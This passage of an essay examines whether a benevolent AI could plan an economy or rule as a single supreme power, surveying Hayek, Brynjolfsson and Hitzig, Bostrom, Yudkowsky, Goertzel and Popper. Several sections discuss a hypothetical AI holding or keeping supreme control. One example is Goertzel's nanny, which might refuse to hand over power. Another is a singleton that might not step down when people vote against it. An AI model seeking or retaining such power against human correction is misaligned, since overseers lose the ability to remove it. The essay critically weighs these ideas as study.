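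The 32-minute result does not show that a computer can now plan an economy. Deza and colleagues generated the problem artificially, as a set of flows through a network, and it had only about 2 million constraints. A plan for 12 million products in a thousand places would need to balance supply and use for each product in each place, which means about 12 billion constraints. No problem they solved had more than 163 million. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. Of the eleven standard test problems they tried, the one they failed to solve had only 32 million quantities.

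Planning on a smaller scale is already routine inside firms. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) describes how Google uses the method to route traffic within its data centres, and how the method helps place and route shipping containers. Shalizi never denied that such planning was possible. He described the difficulties as "about scale, not principle", and expected the range of feasible problems to grow with computing power.

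Fixed costs are a harder problem. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and fuel however few people are on board, and planners can't schedule half a flight. Linear programming assumes that any plan can also be carried out at half the scale, and when this is false, no general method finds the best plan quickly. But a benevolent AI only needs a plan better than what people would otherwise get, and markets aren't guaranteed to find the best plan either when there are fixed costs.

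### Where the numbers come from

Somebody has to supply the figure of 0.4 tonnes of coal for each tonne of steel, however fast the solver is. If the true figure is 0.44, the plan for 100 tonnes of coal falls 2 tonnes short. *Input-output analysis with a sphere packing approach* (2026) explains that such errors matter more for an optimal plan than for a mediocre one, because the optimal plan uses some resources right up to their limits and a small error in the wrong direction breaks one of those limits. The figures in input–output tables are also estimates. A planner can allow for errors by leaving some slack, but the plan then produces a little less. Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, add that errors can grow as they pass from one stage of production to the next. A firm's managers also work with bad figures, but their mistakes harm fewer people.

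*Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (Samothrakis, 2020) proposes to keep the figures up to date by collecting them every day. Managers would report, for example, how much milk they need to make one, two and three pounds of cheese, and software would fit a curve to the answers. Citizens would report what they wanted, and the computer would work out a new plan overnight. In Samothrakis's simulations, an ordinary computer easily handled 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final ones. He calls the objection that a planner would not know what to produce "still very valid", but thinks it matters little for basic needs, because most people want food, shelter, electricity and health care, and these wants change slowly enough to forecast. He would take only such necessities off the market. He also assumes that everyone involved has an interest in cooperating.

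His argument is convincing about quantities. A planner can forecast how many dinners a town will eat, and probably how many old people will want theirs delivered. But the man with the painful denture had his dinners delivered too, and they did him no good. Knowing what most people need is enough to stock a warehouse, but it doesn't show whether an AI could notice someone like him.

A planner must also set weights before it can maximise anything, such as how many bedsheets are worth giving up for another nappy. Cockshott explicitly left this out of *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, writing of the plan's targets, "We do not concern ourselves with how these plan requirements are arrived at." Gmeiner and Harper regard the choice of goals as a political matter. Goodwill doesn't settle it, because an AI that wants everyone to do well must still decide whether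 a hospital or a school gets the builders they both need.

### Moving knowledge to headquarters

The planners' case depends on collecting figures that people can already write down. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, start from the harder case of knowledge that only the person on the spot can use. They ask what would happen to business ownership if AI made that knowledge transferable.

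Their model belongs to the property rights theory of the firm. In a simple example, a headquarters could own two cafés, each with a local manager. A manager can learn what her neighbourhood likes to eat, but no contract can specify how hard she should try. She and headquarters each decide how much effort to put in, and later bargain over the proceeds. Each party gets only part of what its own effort adds, so everyone tends to do too little. Ownership matters because it determines what each party could earn if the bargaining broke down. A manager who owns the shop and the ovens can carry on alone, while one who owns neither gets nothing. The better ownership arrangement in this model is the one that leads people to put in more of the effort that raises the proceeds.

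The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it would add by joining the business, taken over all the orders in which the parties could join one at a time. Headquarters and two managers can join in six orders. In two of them, a given manager joins last, after both of the others. In one, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the other three, she joins before headquarters and adds only what she could produce alone, because the managers cannot team up without it.

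Now let *v* be the value of a little more effort by the manager when she works with headquarters and only her own café is involved. On her own, with her own café, she would achieve a fraction *α* of that. If headquarters controls both cafés and coordinates them, perhaps by buying ingredients together, the value of her effort rises from *v* to *λv*. What she adds to the complete business is the same under either arrangement, so it drops out of the comparison. The rest of her reward for extra effort is *λv*/6 if headquarters owns the cafés, and *v*/6 + *αv*/2 if she owns hers. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

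*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

Headquarters always has at least as strong an incentive when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough for central ownership to be better. If a manager could achieve a fifth as much alone, *α* is 0.2 and coordination must raise the value of her effort by more than 60%. If she could achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then consider Hayek's objection. Suppose a café is useless without its manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood, which she cannot pass on. When headquarters bargains with one manager, it gains nothing from owning the other café, because the person who knows how to run it is missing. The gain *λ* therefore disappears from that part of the bargain. Local ownership is always better in this case, because central ownership adds nothing to headquarters' incentive and takes away the managers' ability to carry on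 alone.

AI changes the result if it can extract the manager's knowledge and send it to headquarters. The knowledge and the café can then move together, and the original condition applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI already does this by making old records readable, learning skills from examples of experts at work, and finding patterns that no human had noticed. They take half-empty journeys and surplus stock from Hayek, add a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream, and say a local shopkeeper would once have known these things best. Walmart can now learn them at its headquarters in Bentonville from its till records.

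The knowledge also has to fit into somebody's head when it arrives. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that people reason consciously at only about 60 bits per second, so a headquarters staffed by humans could not use everything its cafés reported. In the general version of the model there are *N* local units, and headquarters can process only *K* of them. Coordination helps only those it processes, but it owns all of them, so every manager loses the chance to carry on alone. If the units are alike, central ownership wins when

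*λ* > (*N*/*K*)(1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With ten cafés and *α* at 0.2, the second bracket is about 1.24. A headquarters that can process only five cafés needs *λ* to be above 2.49, so coordination must make a manager's effort about two and a half times as valuable. If AI lets it process all ten, the threshold falls to 1.24. With the same cafés and managers, coordination then has to raise the value of effort by only about 24%, instead of 149%.

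### What the model leaves out

These conditions are sufficient for central ownership to be the better arrangement, but it can also be better below the threshold, for instance when headquarters' own efforts matter much more than the managers'. The model also compares only two arrangements, one where headquarters owns as much as it can and one where the managers do. A headquarters that can process information from five cafés might do best to own those five and leave the rest alone, but the formula doesn't cover that option.

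More importantly, the model assumes that AI can make local knowledge transferable, which is what the sceptics doubt when they argue that some knowledge is tacit. The model also leaves out knowledge that arises only when somebody tries something. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that knowledge can travel the other way too: if headquarters' own knowledge became transferable, local ownership might work where it had failed before. For example, an AI could teach the cleaner what a wince at dinner usually means as easily as it could report the wince to the agency.

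The model also describes firms rather than government by a benevolent AI. In the model, headquarters and the managers each want a share of the proceeds, and they decide together at the outset who will own what. There are no voters or police, and nobody has to live under an arrangement they did not agree to. The model counts only the proceeds, so if a manager would rather run her own café badly than somebody else's well, that preference matters only through its effect on her effort. A ruler who wanted the good of everyone would also have to consider the preference itself.

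### Cookies, supermarkets and the limits of the evidence

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support their prediction with cases from American retailing, some from long before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to forecast customer numbers and decide when to mix the dough, which cookies to bake, when to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. The co-founder, Debbi Fields, said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987. Central managers, not local ones, decided what each shop would stock and how much.

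They also report that retailing has become more concentrated. The four largest firms had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and have over 40% today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of American retail spending in 1982, but about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, the share of the top four firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology also tend to grow larger.

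Mrs. Fields and Walmart are good evidence that decisions move to the centre when a company can send the relevant facts there. The figures on concentration are weaker evidence, because a large chain can leave its managers free to decide, and firms also grow by buying their rivals. None of this shows that the decisions improved. Walmart's growth suggests that its system helped in some way, but cheaper goods, tougher bargaining with suppliers and better choices of stock would all have made it grow. Sales figures also don't show what a local manager would have noticed. Finding that out would require comparing shops where managers could overrule the system with similar shops where they couldn't.

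Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that AI has several limits. People are still better at reading some faces and voices. AI does worse on rare cases because it has few examples of them, so radiologists may keep an advantage with unusual scans. It is also worse at predicting highly idiosyncratic preferences. Signals take time to travel, so a machine on Mars has to act without waiting for orders from Earth, and even on Earth some decisions must be made within milliseconds. The law may require a human to decide, or people may prefer one, as they might for criminal sentencing. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the first few kinds of exception to cover a smaller and smaller share of the economy as AI improves.

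They may be right about the economy's share, but a benevolent ruler would care about more than that. Misjudging one person in a hundred is an excellent result for a retailer, but a world government with that error rate would get eighty million people wrong. If the errors fall mostly on those with unusual needs, the same people may suffer each time. Rare cases are also where a person on the spot is most likely to know something that the records don't contain. So the conceded limits are a stronger objection to central government than to central retailing, unless the AI can tell which cases it doesn't understand and leave them to someone else.

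### Acemoglu's reply

The economist Daron Acemoglu rejected an earlier form of the optimists' case before this model appeared. His 2023 column for Project Syndicate argued against "AI socialism", the hope that AI would let central planners find the best allocation for everybody. His reasons included the limits on what a central planner can know and what a powerful one might do.

Acemoglu repeats Hayek's point that an economy must create information as well as process it. He also quotes Hayek's remark that the relevant knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", and infers that not even an all-powerful language model could deal with it. This inference is too quick, because Hayek was complaining that statistics lump unlike things together, and a language model can read a shopkeeper's whole letter without turning it into a statistic. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's examples answer the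 objection about statistics fairly well for anything that leaves a record, but they do not help with information that has yet to be created, like the demand for the Walkman.

Acemoglu's objection about power starts from the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He writes that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as he could. The example doesn't count against an AI that wants everyone to be fed, since Stalin lacked goodwill. But it shows that a system for gathering knowledge is just as useful to a bad ruler as to a good one. A planner who knew where every sack of grain was could send food to the hungry or take it from them, so the stronger the optimists' case about knowledge, the more it matters who controls the centre. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig largely agree. They warn that economic centralisation can concentrate political power, and think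 the danger depends mainly on whether those who hold it are accountable.

Acemoglu also doubts that markets will keep knowledge dispersed if governments leave them alone. In 2023 he saw AI development in the hands of two giant companies, Alphabet and Microsoft, and could easily imagine a large share of humanity getting its information from the same model. Hayek's readers had long used his argument against regulation, but Acemoglu thinks those who value decentralisation may now need regulation to preserve it. His worry would apply even to a benevolent model, because if most people formed their opinions by consulting it and it then surveyed them to find out what they knew, it would partly be collecting its own answers.

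## The case for one benevolent AI with supreme power

Defenders of a singleton start from harms that continue even when everybody knows the relevant facts. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander popularised this argument in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. He imagines a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would make $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so they all make nothing. A filter that costs $300 a month removes one farm's waste, and if everybody runs one, every farm makes $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1, so every farmer has an incentive to do it.

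More local knowledge would not help, because the farmers already understand the lake perfectly. Leaving the decision to each farmer, the person on the spot, ruins the water. Alexander thought the same logic drove arms races and much else. He argued that in the long run, only a single power that stood above all the competitors and cared about human values could stop competition from gradually destroying those values.

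### Ten states and a safeguard

Suppose ten states each have a safeguard against dangerous research, such as strict checks on who may order certain germs. Each safeguard places a burden of 3 units on its owner and gives a benefit of 1 unit to each of the ten states, including the owner. A state that drops its safeguard avoids the burden of 3 and loses a benefit of 1, so it gains 2 whatever the others do. All ten therefore drop theirs, and the total net benefit is 0. If an enforcer made them all keep their safeguards, each state would receive a benefit of 10 and bear a burden of 3, for a total net benefit of 70.

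This enforcer needs a lot of power but hardly any local knowledge, so even a firm sceptic about central knowledge could support it. The case changes if the safeguard costs 12 in some states, perhaps because their hospitals depend on the same germs, and only those states know it. The safeguard isn't worth having there, since it brings the whole world only 10. If there are *k* such states, an enforcer that imposes the same rule on every state achieves 70 − 9*k*, while one that can identify and exempt those states achieves 70 − 7*k*.

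| High-cost states | No enforcer | Same rule for all | Discerning enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 0 | 43 | 49 |
| 7 | 0 | 7 | 21 |
| 8 | 0 | −2 | 14 |

The crude rule is far better than no rule when there are three high-cost states, but worse than no rule when there are eight. A powerful enforcer that lacks discernment can therefore do more harm than having no ruler, however kind it is.

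The enforcer can't rely on states to report what their safeguards cost, because a low-cost state gains 2 by pretending to be a high-cost one. If the enforcer believed every state, none would have safeguards and all would be back at 0. Even with perfect information, exempting eight states leaves the other two worse off than if no state had safeguards, because each pays 3 and receives only 2. The enforcer then has to decide whether the eight should compensate them.

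### Bostrom's larger problems

Bostrom recommends a good singleton as a way to address larger problems. It could end arms races, which are expensive even when they don't lead to war. It could prevent a race to colonise space that would use up resources everyone might have shared, which the economist Robin Hanson's model predicts will happen without a singleton. It could also change which traits competition rewards, in case evolution is leading to a terrible outcome. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes an extreme version of that danger, in which a highly sophisticated future economy contains nobody capable of enjoying it.

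He also hopes a singleton would stop one state or small group from gaining a decisive technological lead and using it against the rest of humanity. This solution resembles the danger it is meant to prevent, since it gives one agency supreme power before another can take it. He argues that a singleton created before anyone gained such a lead could share the benefits more fairly, which is plausible if its goodwill is certain.

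Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. As historical evidence, he cites the growth of human organisation from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. But this trend has not been steady, as empires have broken up into dozens of new states since 1945. Even a steady trend wouldn't show that forming a singleton would be good.

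### A world that invention could destroy

The case for a supreme power becomes more urgent if technology keeps making destruction easier. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Inventions can't be uninvented, and Bostrom thinks we have avoided a black ball so far by luck.

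He asks what would have happened if anybody could have made a nuclear bomb from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, and governments could not have confiscated all the glass. Among millions of people, somebody would have used such a bomb out of hatred, for extortion, or just to see what happened. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew that until physicists worked it out.

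The hypothesis is that, if technology continues to develop, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing even the most widely condemned acts, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

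Only some of Bostrom's scenarios resemble the fish farms. In one, whichever nuclear power strikes first survives almost unharmed, so each side attacks for fear that the other will. In another, global warming is several times worse than it really is, and billions of people each contribute a little to a catastrophe. He suggests that a private gain of less than 1% of income might tempt half the world to contribute. The easy bomb is a different kind of problem because all but a handful of people already want to prevent its use.

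Persuasion would do little to reduce the danger from that handful. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would cut this sort of risk by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows in advance how many destroyers a new weapon would need, and the number could equally well be one, ten, a hundred or a thousand. Halving the number of would-be destroyers makes a difference only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one, a range of just 0.3 orders of magnitude.

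He concludes that a general defence would need extremely effective policing within states and strong governance above them. In his deliberately unpleasant illustration of the policing, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that AI monitors in real time, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. A supreme AI could in principle monitor people without human officers, who might abuse what they saw.

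Bostrom's argument supports a power to suppress acts that nearly everybody condemns and to settle interstate conflicts that could devastate civilisation. It gives no reason to let that power run hospitals or decide what people eat. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also doesn't claim that its dangers outweigh those of surveillance and world government.

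A supreme power has no special advantage against a black ball that everyone believes is safe. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom imagines a similar mistake about a technology that could destroy the world. Even people who cooperated perfectly would go ahead with it if they all believed it was safe. A singleton could make the same mistake, so it would need good judgment as well as power.

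### Whether treaties could do the same work

The need for global governance doesn't by itself show that there must be a supreme agency. Take the first version of the ten-state example, where every safeguard costs 3, and suppose the same choice comes up every year. The states agree that if any of them drops its safeguard, all the others will permanently drop theirs too. A state that keeps the agreement gets 7 a year. A state that cheats gets 9 in the first year, since it enjoys the other nine safeguards without paying for its own, and nothing after that. If each state values next year's benefits at a fraction *δ* of this year's, keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

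7/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 9

which means that *δ* must be at least 2/9. A state need only value next year at about 22% of this year, so even quite short-sighted governments would cooperate without an enforcer.

But a state may cheat anyway, betting that the others won't carry out the threat. The nine others would still get 6 each if they kept their safeguards, and they would have to give that up to punish the cheat. A penalty that falls only on the cheat, such as a tariff costing it more than 2 a year, is more believable if other states will bear the expense of imposing it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 worked partly this way. Its members restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the agreement, and every member of the United Nations has since joined.

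The calculation also assumes that there will always be a next year in which to punish a cheat. In Bostrom's first-strike scenario there may not be, because the cheat destroys the states that would have punished it. Unequal costs can also prevent agreement. In the version with eight high-cost states, the two that should keep their safeguards each lose 1 by doing so, so they would sign only if the others paid them.

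Bostrom's main evidence against relying on agreements is the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of negotiation removed only part of the danger. At the peak they had about 70,000 warheads between them. He argues that treaties are slow because countries hold out for better terms or change their minds, whereas a new technology might leave only days to respond. But he also gives treaties some credit for limiting nuclear weapons to nine states. The record suggests that agreements can reduce such a danger, but it doesn't show that they can be trusted to remove it.

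AI might improve that record without ruling. Bostrom accepts that better surveillance could make arms-reduction treaties easier to verify. An AI inspector that all ten states trusted could report which of them had dropped a safeguard and leave the punishment to the states. This wouldn't help against a sudden first strike, but it would help with slower dangers that give states time to react.

Bostrom's definition of a singleton also includes some systems of mutual enforcement. In his original essay on singletons, he imagines a moral code whose followers give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people follow it and can detect those who don't, the rest have a selfish reason to join. If the code guided the whole world's behaviour closely enough, he would count it as a singleton, although nobody would be in charge. Not all the benefits he claims for singletons are therefore arguments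 for a supreme AI. Its defenders also have to show that no arrangement among equals would be fast and reliable enough, and their case is much stronger for sudden, decisive weapons than for pollution.

### Working out what people would want

To avoid the crude rule in the ten-state example, a supreme AI needs a way to discover what is good for people who may not tell it, or may not know. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that it should work out what people would want if they were better informed and wiser. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was, which is box B.

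Extrapolating a person's volition means predicting what they would choose under better conditions. For humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky described the result as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and were more the people we wished to be. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and gives as his reason that Steve is dangerous. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that a calmer Fred would be horrified. It concludes that his volition does not include the murder. The AI must also predict how people would have changed if they had grown up further together, because nobody forms all their values alone.

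The AI's evidence might be a complete readout of each person's brain, or an approximate model of the person's mind, along with everything else the AI knows. Yudkowsky admitted that getting from this evidence to a volition was "something complicated", and he did not say how to do this.

He did propose that the AI keep track of three kinds of doubt. Spread means that the AI can't predict what the person would want. Muddle means that the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the AI's conclusion to the person as they are now, from conclusions they would readily agree with to ones they would find incomprehensible.

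A brain readout could capture tacit knowledge without anyone having to put it into words, and it could show that the old man's denture hurt even if he never complained. But an AI that works out what people would want if they knew more must already know more than they do. Yudkowsky therefore partly assumes that Hayek's knowledge problem is already solved. He specifies what a benevolent AI should do with people's knowledge, but leaves collecting and interpreting it to a machine of unknown design.

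Knowledge that doesn't exist yet, like the demand for the Walkman before it went on sale, is harder still to obtain, because the AI couldn't read it from anyone's brain and would have to predict it. Yudkowsky conceded that social interaction was probably too complex to predict in practice, though he thought the same was true of individual volition. Where the future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, he wanted the AI to leave their options open. If he is right about how hard prediction is, an AI that followed his proposal honestly might leave people a great deal of freedom.

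### When people's wishes conflict

The AI is supposed to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough, which is what Yudkowsky meant by coherence. This differs from a majority vote, because a weak, muddled preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. The AI also needs less agreement to stop something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would very probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, the AI may have good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill our lives with them. When the uncertainty becomes too great, a young AI should ask its programmers or shut itself down rather than guess.

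Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the idea, applies this to everyday disagreements. If nearly everyone agrees that they don't want an AI to kill them, but their tastes in pizza toppings differ, the AI should protect their lives and let them choose their own toppings. If two people want juice and the AI can bring only one kind, it should look for one they both like. If there isn't one, it could toss a coin to decide whose preference comes first, then choose a kind that person likes and the other doesn't mind.

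Coin tosses work less well for serious conflicts. Bostrom suggested that rival moral theories might bargain as if in a parliament. In one version, if the parties fail to agree, one of them is chosen at random to be dictator. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky credited Thomas Cederborg with finding a fatal flaw in applying this version to people. Suppose 99 people in 100 would create a heaven worth 1 to everybody, and the last would create a hell worth −100 to everybody else. A random dictator is then worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to each of the 99, slightly worse than nothing. They would do better to give the last person almost everything he demanded in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky concluded that a random dictator was an unacceptable starting point for bargaining, and that anyone who could miss the flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably clever enough to build such an AI.

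The ten states show why some conflicts would remain even with a better procedure. Their peoples might all agree, after reflection, that the two cheap safeguards should stay, but never agree on how much the eight exempt states owe the other two. An AI that stayed out of every unresolved conflict would be deciding to let the two states pay.

Yudkowsky also saw a danger that people would use the idea to overrule one another. Between humans, he wrote, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thought different precautions applied to a superintelligent machine, which might predict Fred much better and would not share the human urge to meddle. That may be true, but Fred could not check it independently. To him, the AI would look much like Plato's physician, who treats patients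 whether or not they consent.

### A nanny with a limited term

Even supporters of this goal do not recommend it for the first powerful AI. Arbital describes it as far too difficult and recommends starting with an AI that performs a limited task. In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a supreme AI with more limited aims. His AI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than humans and have access to surveillance systems and robots worldwide. It would mainly hold back dangerous technologies, including more advanced AI, until people understood them better. Meanwhile, it would help end disease and scarcity.

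Goertzel tried to build restraints into the nanny's goals. It would not rapidly increase its own intelligence, and would avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. The nanny would need to know far less about people than Yudkowsky's AI, because it would have to prevent a few kinds of disaster rather than work out everybody's deepest wishes.

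The time limit is only partly reassuring. If the nanny judged in its final year that the successor was unsafe, its concern for humanity would be a reason to stay in power. Goertzel wanted its goals to be hard to change to guard against this kind of problem, but that rigidity would itself be a problem if he had chosen the wrong goals.

### Recent defences of concentrated power

A more recent argument concerns an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that obeys people rather than ruling by its own values. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Seth Herd argues that one person controlling such an ASI might be less dangerous than many people each controlling one.

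Herd argues against sharing advanced AI because it can invent new weapons and build still more powerful AI. Defenders would have to win in every field of conflict, while an attacker would need to win in only one. If there were 20 kinds of attack and defenders had an independent 95% chance of stopping each, they would have about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of stopping them all. Preventing every attack would require close monitoring of computers and factories everywhere. Whoever did the monitoring would hold the concentrated power that sharing the technology was meant to avoid.

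Herd also rejects the saying that power corrupts. In his view the struggle for power corrupts, and completely secure power would tend to improve people. Past rulers feared overthrow, depended on their subjects' labour and had advisers who lied to them. As an example of bad information, he cites a regional party chief who promised Khrushchev to triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that output collapsed in later years. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have honest advice and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing himself. Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99%, and the chance of a truly horrible one at 1 to 10%. He says he is very uncertain, and no ruler has ever held such power, so there is little evidence to test his estimates against.

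One reader of the post summed up the theory as "the real dictatorship has never been tried" and argued that people who torture others for a small profit are not victims of their incentives, because a decent person would resist the same temptation. Herd replied that most powerful people still have more empathy than sadism, and that profit would no longer matter to someone whose machine could produce almost anything. This reply addresses greed better than character, because an all-powerful ruler might still want admiration, or want people to live by his religion, and wealth doesn't satisfy those wishes.

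In a debate published alongside the post, Herd's opponent pointed to King Leopold II, who treated Belgians well but brutalized the Congolese, over whom he had far more power. The opponent also doubted that a ruler would accept honest advice, since he could just as easily order a machine that flattered him. These objections are much weaker against an AI that is itself benevolent, because its conduct would not depend on a human owner's character. For the same reason, Herd's claim that secure power improves people does not support the case for such an AI. His argument that many independent owners of superintelligence would be too dangerous still applies.

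His opponent disputed that too, arguing that everyone else's technology improves along with the attackers'. Another AI might cure a virus made in a basement, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. If these defences share the same underlying improvements, the 20 chances in the calculation are not independent, and 36% is too pessimistic. But a single weapon that spreads faster than anyone can respond would prove Herd right. Neither side has good evidence about future weapons, and the case for one supreme power depends heavily on which side is right. Herd himself would prefer that nobody build a superintelligence until people understand the risks better.

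## The case against a single supreme AI, even a kind one

The case for a singleton is that many independent powers might fail to stop certain dangers. Pluralists can accept that these dangers are real, and even that a benevolent AI would know enough to prevent them. They object to supreme power itself, and most of their objections apply however kind and well informed the AI is.

### Mistakes that nobody else can correct

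In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that political theory should ask how to arrange institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage, instead of asking who should rule, as it had since Plato. The physicist David Deutsch built on this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), judging a system of government by how easily people can detect bad rulers and bad policies and remove them without violence. People need this ability even under a kind ruler, because kind people also make mistakes, often without knowing it. Deutsch thinks any mind, however clever, will make such mistakes, because solving one problem always reveals others.

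Suppose any authority designing a school system has a 5% chance of getting it badly wrong. If twenty independent authorities each teach a twentieth of the world's children, on average one of them will fail, and the parents there can see that children elsewhere read better. If one authority runs every school, there is a 95% chance that no children are badly taught and a 5% chance that all of them are. The expected number of badly taught children is the same at first. But a failing authority among the twenty can copy one that succeeded, while a single authority has nothing to compare its results with and may take much longer to notice that it has failed.

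A well-informed AI could run twenty different school systems itself, but it would judge them all by its own standards. If it scored schools only on reading and arithmetic, all twenty could do well while making children miserable. Parents might complain, but as long as the AI alone decides what counts as failure, it can accept the misery in exchange for good scores.

Independent powers can share a mistake too. Almost every country used leaded petrol for decades, and the last, Algeria, stopped selling it for cars only in 2021. But nobody had the power to stop countries from giving it up early, and those that did provided evidence for the others.

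The worst outcome is lock-in, a state of affairs that the people living under it can no longer change. A singleton comes close to this by definition, since it can defeat any threat to its supremacy. Its defenders can answer that an AI aware of its own fallibility would bind itself in advance, as Goertzel's nanny would with its 200-year limit, or would promise to step down if enough people voted against it. These safeguards help only if the AI would give up power even when it was sure the voters were wrong, since that is the case they are meant for. But if the AI would do that, the voters are supreme rather than the AI.

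Defenders can also point out that other mistakes besides lock-in are irreversible. If Bostrom's easy bomb existed, a public that voted the AI out might not survive long enough to reinstate it. Popper's approach assumes that a society survives its mistakes and can learn from them. This is usually true of mistakes in schools, medicine and law, but not of one that allows a weapon to kill everyone.

### What happened under human autocrats

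Many countries have had rulers whom nobody could easily remove, and economists have tried to measure how much difference those rulers made. This is difficult because a bad economy can bring down a leader, so a change in growth may cause a change of ruler rather than result from it. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. For the 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000 with usable figures, they compared average growth in the five years before and after each death.

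The two averages will differ by chance even if leaders don't matter. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of yearly growth and *T* the number of years in each average. Chance alone then gives the difference between the averages a variance of 2*σ*²/*T*. Now suppose that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds *θ* to yearly growth, and that successive leaders are unrelated. Replacing one with another adds 2*θ*² to the variance. The actual variance divided by the variance expected from chance is therefore

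*J* = 1 + *Tθ*²/*σ*²

Jones and Olken estimated *J* at 1.312. With *T* at 5 years and *σ* at 6 percentage points, *θ* is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, a large effect. The result was borderline on one of their two statistical tests (*p* = 0.057) and clearer on the other (*p* = 0.017). For the 29 autocrats, *J* was 1.621, which makes *θ* about 2.1 points. For the 22 democratic leaders, *J* was 1.000, the value chance alone would produce. Among autocrats, Jones and Olken found a strong effect for the nine who ruled without political parties but could not detect an effect for the fifteen whose countries had parties.

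On average, growth changed little after a leader's death, falling by just 0.1 percentage points. China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year afterwards, and Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel but grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash. Other countries did worse or about the same after losing their leader. The individual leader therefore seems to matter more under autocracy, for better or worse. Jones and Olken note that democratic institutions might have prevented Machel's disastrous policies, but might also have held back Deng Xiaoping's successful ones.

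Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, asked whether good autocrats turn up more often than luck would produce. They compared growth under 661 autocrats in 133 countries between 1858 and 2010 with the average for all countries and years. If rulers made no difference, about 2.5% of autocrats would look significantly good by chance and another 2.5% significantly bad. They found that 3.3% looked good, which could easily be luck (*p* = 0.24), and 6.8% looked bad, more than twice what chance would produce. Growth fell under the bad autocrats, but it was not significantly higher in the five or ten years after the good ones took power than it had been before, so the good ones mostly seem to have inherited a boom.

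This is weaker evidence against benevolent autocrats than it sounds, because growth varies so much from year to year. The average autocrat in the data ruled for about nine years. If yearly growth varies by 6 points, as it did in Jones and Olken's countries, a nine-year average is uncertain by about 6/√9 = 2 points. A ruler would then have to beat the world average by about 4 points a year to count as good, and the test would usually miss one who added 2 points. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, conclude that average growth during a leader's tenure is largely useless for measuring his contribution, and Rizio and Skali's main test relies on that average. Growth can also be high under a selfish ruler who profits when his country gets richer, so Rizio and Skali treat their figure as an upper limit on how common benevolence is.

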